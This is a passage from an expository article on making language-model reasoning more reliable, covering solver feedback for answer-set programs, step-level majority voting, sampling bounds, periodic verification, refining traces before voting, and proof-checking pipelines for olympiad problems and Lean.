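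| Final program | Without revisions | With revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't compile | 360 | 18 |
| Runs out of time | 17 | 9 |
| Has no solution | 116 | 104 |
| Gives a wrong solution | 117 | 127 |

Revision mainly turned code that didn't compile into code that runs. Failures fell by 352 in total, and programs that didn't compile account for 342 of these. The models probably fixed some errors of logic too, since some of those programs must also have had faulty rules.

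The solver's messages explain this pattern. When a program doesn't compile, the solver reports an error that the model can act on. When the rules contradict each other, it reports that no answer set exists but doesn't identify the rule at fault. A wrong solution is somewhat more useful than that message because the model can compare it with the puzzle. However, the solver can't check whether the program matches the question. If a model translated "three quarters" as "two thirds" in the pen problem, the solver would return 64 pens sold and a profit of 32 euros, with no sign of an error.

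The model also decides for itself when to stop, so this loop is only partly an outside check. Of the results each model accepted, 5% were wrong for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 37% for DeepSeek-V3. Three of the five models also did worse with revisions on a test that asked whether a conclusion holds in at least one answer set. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 71.0% to 55.3%, and even Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 97.5% to 93.8%.

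The solver's language matters too. Ishay and Lee ran the same loop with a solver for ordinary logic, in which a new fact can never cancel an earlier conclusion. This version did well on the logic grids. But on questions about which conclusions hold in every answer set, it averaged 35.8%, barely better than guessing, while the ASP version averaged 92.9%. The models had no good way to express "unless" in ordinary logic, and mostly answered "unknown".

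The main results compare revision with a single attempt. Most of the first failures were programs that didn't compile, so a model that wrote new programs until one compiled might have achieved part of the same gain.

### Voting on each step

Many steps can't be checked by a program, but a model can answer the same step several times and take a vote. On a long problem, voting on each step works much better than voting on whole solutions, because nearly every whole solution contains an error.

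In 1952 the mathematician John von Neumann studied computers built from unreliable parts. He alternated each stage of computation with a stage of error correction, such as a majority vote over copies of a signal, as Tan, Ho and Chuang (2024) explain in *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise*. This keeps errors from building up if the parts fail rarely enough. With three copies, the vote can correct errors in a signal as long as each part fails less than one time in six. Tan and colleagues show that this limit is higher when a signal has more than two possible values and errors are spread evenly across the wrong ones, because the wrong values then rarely outvote the right one.

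*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies step-level voting to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

Each call to the model covered a single move. The prompt contained the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model replied with the next move and the resulting position. A program repeated the call until one reply was k votes ahead of every other. Earlier mistakes in the text had made new ones more likely in the experiments of Sinha and colleagues, but that couldn't happen here because each step received only its parent in the dependency graph.

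If a reply is right with probability p, and all the wrong replies agree with one another, which is the worst case, the vote picks the right move with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

The chance of a perfect solution is this probability raised to the power of the number of moves. With p = 0.999, a model that answers each move once has practically no chance of getting a million moves right. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves.

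With k = 3, OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1-mini solved the whole puzzle without an error, so a very long chain can succeed even when a fairly weak model writes it. But the prompt supplied the strategy, and a short program could have solved the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues describe the task as a test of carrying out a plan, not of finding one. Most reasoning problems don't come divided into a million small steps of the same kind, each with one correct result that a program can match exactly.

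### How many samples a step needs

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, prove a more general bound. Take a chain of n steps. At each step, if everything before it is correct, the model gives the right result with probability p. There are at most A possible wrong results, and each has a probability of at most p − γ. The right result is therefore the likeliest one at every step, and γ is its lead over the strongest rival. If a program draws

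m ≥ (2/γ²) × ln(A × n/δ)

independent samples at each step and keeps the most frequent result, the chance of any error in the whole chain is at most δ.

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of random samples. By this inequality, a particular wrong result ties with or beats the right one with probability at most exp(−mγ²/2). Summing this bound over A wrong results and n steps gives A × n × exp(−mγ²/2), which is at most δ for the m above.

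Suppose a chain has 50 steps, and at each one the model gives the right result 60% of the time and the most common of four wrong results 30% of the time. The right result then has a lead of 30 percentage points. Without voting, the chain has less than a one in 100 billion chance of containing no errors. According to the formula, reducing the chance of any error to 5% takes 185 samples per step, or 9,250 calls in total. The number of samples per step depends much more on the lead than on the length of the chain. Doubling the number of steps raises it only to 200, while halving the lead raises it to 738.

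These numbers are sufficient, but fewer samples can be enough. If the program stops as soon as one result is ten votes ahead, as in the Towers of Hanoi experiment, it reaches about the same reliability with roughly 33 samples per step on average.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that, on some problems, no method that samples only at the current step can avoid this growth with chain length. Their example is a tree of choices in which the branches after a wrong choice look just like those after a right one, so nothing later reveals the mistake.

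### Checks between steps

A reliable check needs far fewer samples than a vote. If a perfect checker examines each result and the model retries each step until a result passes, the same 50 steps take an average of 83 attempts and 83 checks.

A program can sometimes save compute by checking every few steps instead of after each one, and returning to the last point that passed if a check fails. Zhao and colleagues show that when errors are rare and checks take little enough compute, the best interval is roughly the square root of c/e, where c is the compute a check takes relative to a call and e is the error rate per step. At an error rate of 1%, for example, a check that takes as much compute as four calls should come about every 20 steps.

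They tested this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 calculations with very large numbers. In one set of trials without correction, the model got 51 of 100 chains right. With a check after every four steps, it got 99 of 100 right, using about 25 calls per chain in total. The checker was a program that could calculate the correct result of each segment itself, so the gain shows what perfect feedback can do. A model that checks its own work would do less well.

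Another test used chains of 16 problems from MATH-500, linked so that each problem used the answer to an earlier one. GPT-6 Astra solved all 70 chains when it received only the results each problem needed and a verifier checked every answer. It solved 65 when it handled each chain in a single call, and 67 when it worked step by step with the whole history in its prompt. The selective prompts were about a tenth as long as those with the full history. But the scores differ by only a few chains, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the verifier from that of the shorter prompts.

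### Why shared mistakes defeat a vote

Extra samples don't help a vote when the most common answer is wrong, as with the hardest AIME problems that Liu, Zheng and colleagues studied. The most common answer can be wrong when the question is easy to misread or when the training data contains a common misconception.

A model's average accuracy doesn't determine whether voting will fix its mistakes. Suppose a model gets 90% of steps right on average. If it has a 90% chance of being right on every step, a vote will correct almost all of its mistakes. If it is always right on nine tenths of the steps and always makes the same mistake on each of the others, a vote will correct none of them, and a long chain will almost certainly fail however many samples the program draws.

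Real models are somewhere in between. Meyerson and colleagues ran a pilot test of 10,000 Towers of Hanoi moves twice, and the model got no move wrong both times. In the full puzzle, however, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than independent errors would explain, at least when a lenient program tried to extract a move from badly formatted or overlong replies. One move took 18 rounds of voting. Zhao and colleagues also found that error rates varied sharply from one calculation to another.

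In the Towers of Hanoi experiment, replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Meyerson and colleagues therefore discarded replies that were too long or badly formatted and asked again, which reduced the number of shared errors. They also suggest rewording the prompt between samples or using different models. Either could reduce shared errors caused by a particular phrasing, but neither will help if every model misunderstands the problem in the same way.

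### Refining eight traces before a vote

Revision and voting can also be combined. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) had a model write eight traces for each problem and revise every trace four times without outside feedback. In each round, the model continued or rewrote the trace, criticised it, and corrected it. They then took a majority vote over the eight final answers.

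The experiments covered four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and five sets of mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy. The third column shows the results when a separate reward model picks the best of the eight original traces. The last column gives the estimated computation, assuming that a vote over eight answers takes eight times as much as one answer.

| Model | Vote over eight traces | Reward model picks one | Refined, then vote | Computation relative to the vote |
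|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.0% | 42.2% | 44.6% | 6 times |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.2% | 15.0% | 25.7% | 34 times |
| Ministral-8B | 22.0% | 25.2% | 29.5% | 21 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% | 23.3% | 24.9% | 23 times |

Refinement had the best average for every model, but some test sets are very small. Each AIME set has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, and the averages give these sets as much weight as the 500 problems from MATH. On the AMC, another competition, Ministral-8B scored between 22.5% and 45.0% depending on the number of traces and rounds, without a clear pattern.

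The largest gain, Qwen2.5-1.5B's rise from 29.4% to 58.0% on MATH, is also the hardest to interpret. The model still reached 55.6% without the criticism, so most of the improvement came from rewriting the solution rather than finding errors in it. Some of it may also have come from fixing the format.

Corrections to single traces were unreliable. For some models and rounds, they changed more right answers to wrong than wrong answers to right. The vote can still improve, because the new wrong answers often differ from each other while the corrected answers match.

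A vote over final answers can't detect faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer, as happens in the paper's own example of a successful correction. The model gives the correct angle, 28°, throughout. In the second round, it criticises its argument using an equation that would make the angle negative, but still writes a better argument. By the fourth round, it has returned to a mistaken assumption from the first.

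### A fair comparison with a majority vote

With eight traces, four rounds and three calls per round, refinement takes 104 calls per problem, while the vote in the table takes eight. Bilal and colleagues report the points refinement gains per unit of extra computation, which are positive for all four models. But this doesn't show whether a larger vote would have gained as much, and they say that it isn't an equal-budget comparison.

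With the same amount of compute, the vote would include roughly 48 answers for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 270 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Bilal and colleagues argue that extra samples add little, because 32 traces for an AIME problem fell into only about 2.5 groups of similar reasoning on average. The argument is reasonable, but measuring the larger vote's accuracy would be more convincing.

A fair test would start both methods from the same traces and give them equal computation, counting the text the model rereads as well as the text it writes. It would also compare them at several amounts of computation, since accuracy from voting tends to level off. The grading program would have to extract an answer from every trace, so that fixing an answer's format doesn't count as better reasoning. If revision can use an outside check, the other method should be able to use it too, to choose among fresh attempts.

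The experiment by Kumar and colleagues, in which revision beat a vote over the same number of solutions, comes closer to this standard. But they had trained their model specifically to revise, so the result may not carry over to models without that training.

### Writing, checking and revising proofs

Voting is of little use for proofs, because two correct proofs of the same theorem can look completely different. Systems that write proofs therefore usually have a model generate a proof, check it and revise it.

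Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built such a loop for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading competition for school students:

1. The model writes a proof.
2. It reviews the proof and tries to improve it.
3. The same model, with a different prompt, acts as a verifier and lists errors and gaps.
4. Optionally, the model reviews this list and removes false alarms.
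5. The model revises the proof and returns it to the verifier.
6. The program accepts a proof that passes the verifier five times, and rejects one that keeps failing.

The verifier's instructions informally use a dependency graph. When the verifier finds a serious error, it skips the steps that rely on that error but still checks the independent parts of the proof.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, the loop solved five of the six problems. MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions, had measured scores of 21% to 38% for the same models when each wrote 32 solutions and selected one as its best. MathArena also ran the loop with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a university competition, where it scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for the model alone.

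This is strong evidence that the whole system works, but it doesn't show how much revision contributes. Huang and Yang ran the procedure "some number of times" on each problem and don't say how many. They also note that Gemini almost always used up its limit of 32,768 thinking tokens on the first draft, so part of the benefit may come from the additional thinking tokens. They don't report a test that would isolate the effect of revision by replacing every correction with a new proof written from scratch, while keeping the verifier and the total computation the same.

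In the earlier calculation, the verifier accepted 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, and an accepted answer to a hard question was correct only 23% of the time. According to a formula by Zhao and colleagues, requiring an answer to pass five independent checks raises this to 94%, but only a third of correct answers pass all five.

The five checks aren't really independent, though, when the same model does all of them. If the model shares the misconception behind a false claim, it may accept the claim every time. Huang and Yang found that their verifier seldom missed serious errors and that another run usually caught the ones it did miss, but they didn't measure this.

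The other danger is false alarms, which can lead the model to rewrite a valid proof. To address this, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trained one model to find faults in proofs and added a second check, called meta-verification, of whether the reported faults are real. It then rewarded the proof-writing model for finding and fixing problems before submitting a proof. DeepSeek-R1's training, by contrast, required only the final answer to be right.

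### What a proof checker certifies

Lean, a programming language for mathematics, removes the need to trust a model's judgement of a proof. Its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and results it has already verified. Huang and Yang cite AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that wrote proofs in Lean and contributed to a silver-medal score on the 2024 IMO problems. They chose ordinary language for their own system because formal proofs are long and hard for most mathematicians to read.

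A proof checker such as Lean is close to ideal for revision. A proof that passes needs no further changes, so later rounds can't spoil it, and a wrong proof can't pass however often the model tries. The checker also shows where a proof fails, but the cause may be earlier. If an early lemma is true but too weak, Lean accepts it and reports the failure at the later step that needs a stronger one.

The guarantee covers only the formal statement, which a person or a model has to translate from the original question. Suppose the shop in the pen problem sold only 24 pens. It would take in 48 euros after spending 96, a loss of 48 euros. If the translator defines the profit as a natural number, Lean calculates 48 − 96 as 0, because its subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero. Lean would then accept a proof that the shop broke even. The proof is valid, but revising it can't fix the mismatch between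 the formal statement and the original question. Someone still has to compare the two, although this is usually much less work than checking the proof.
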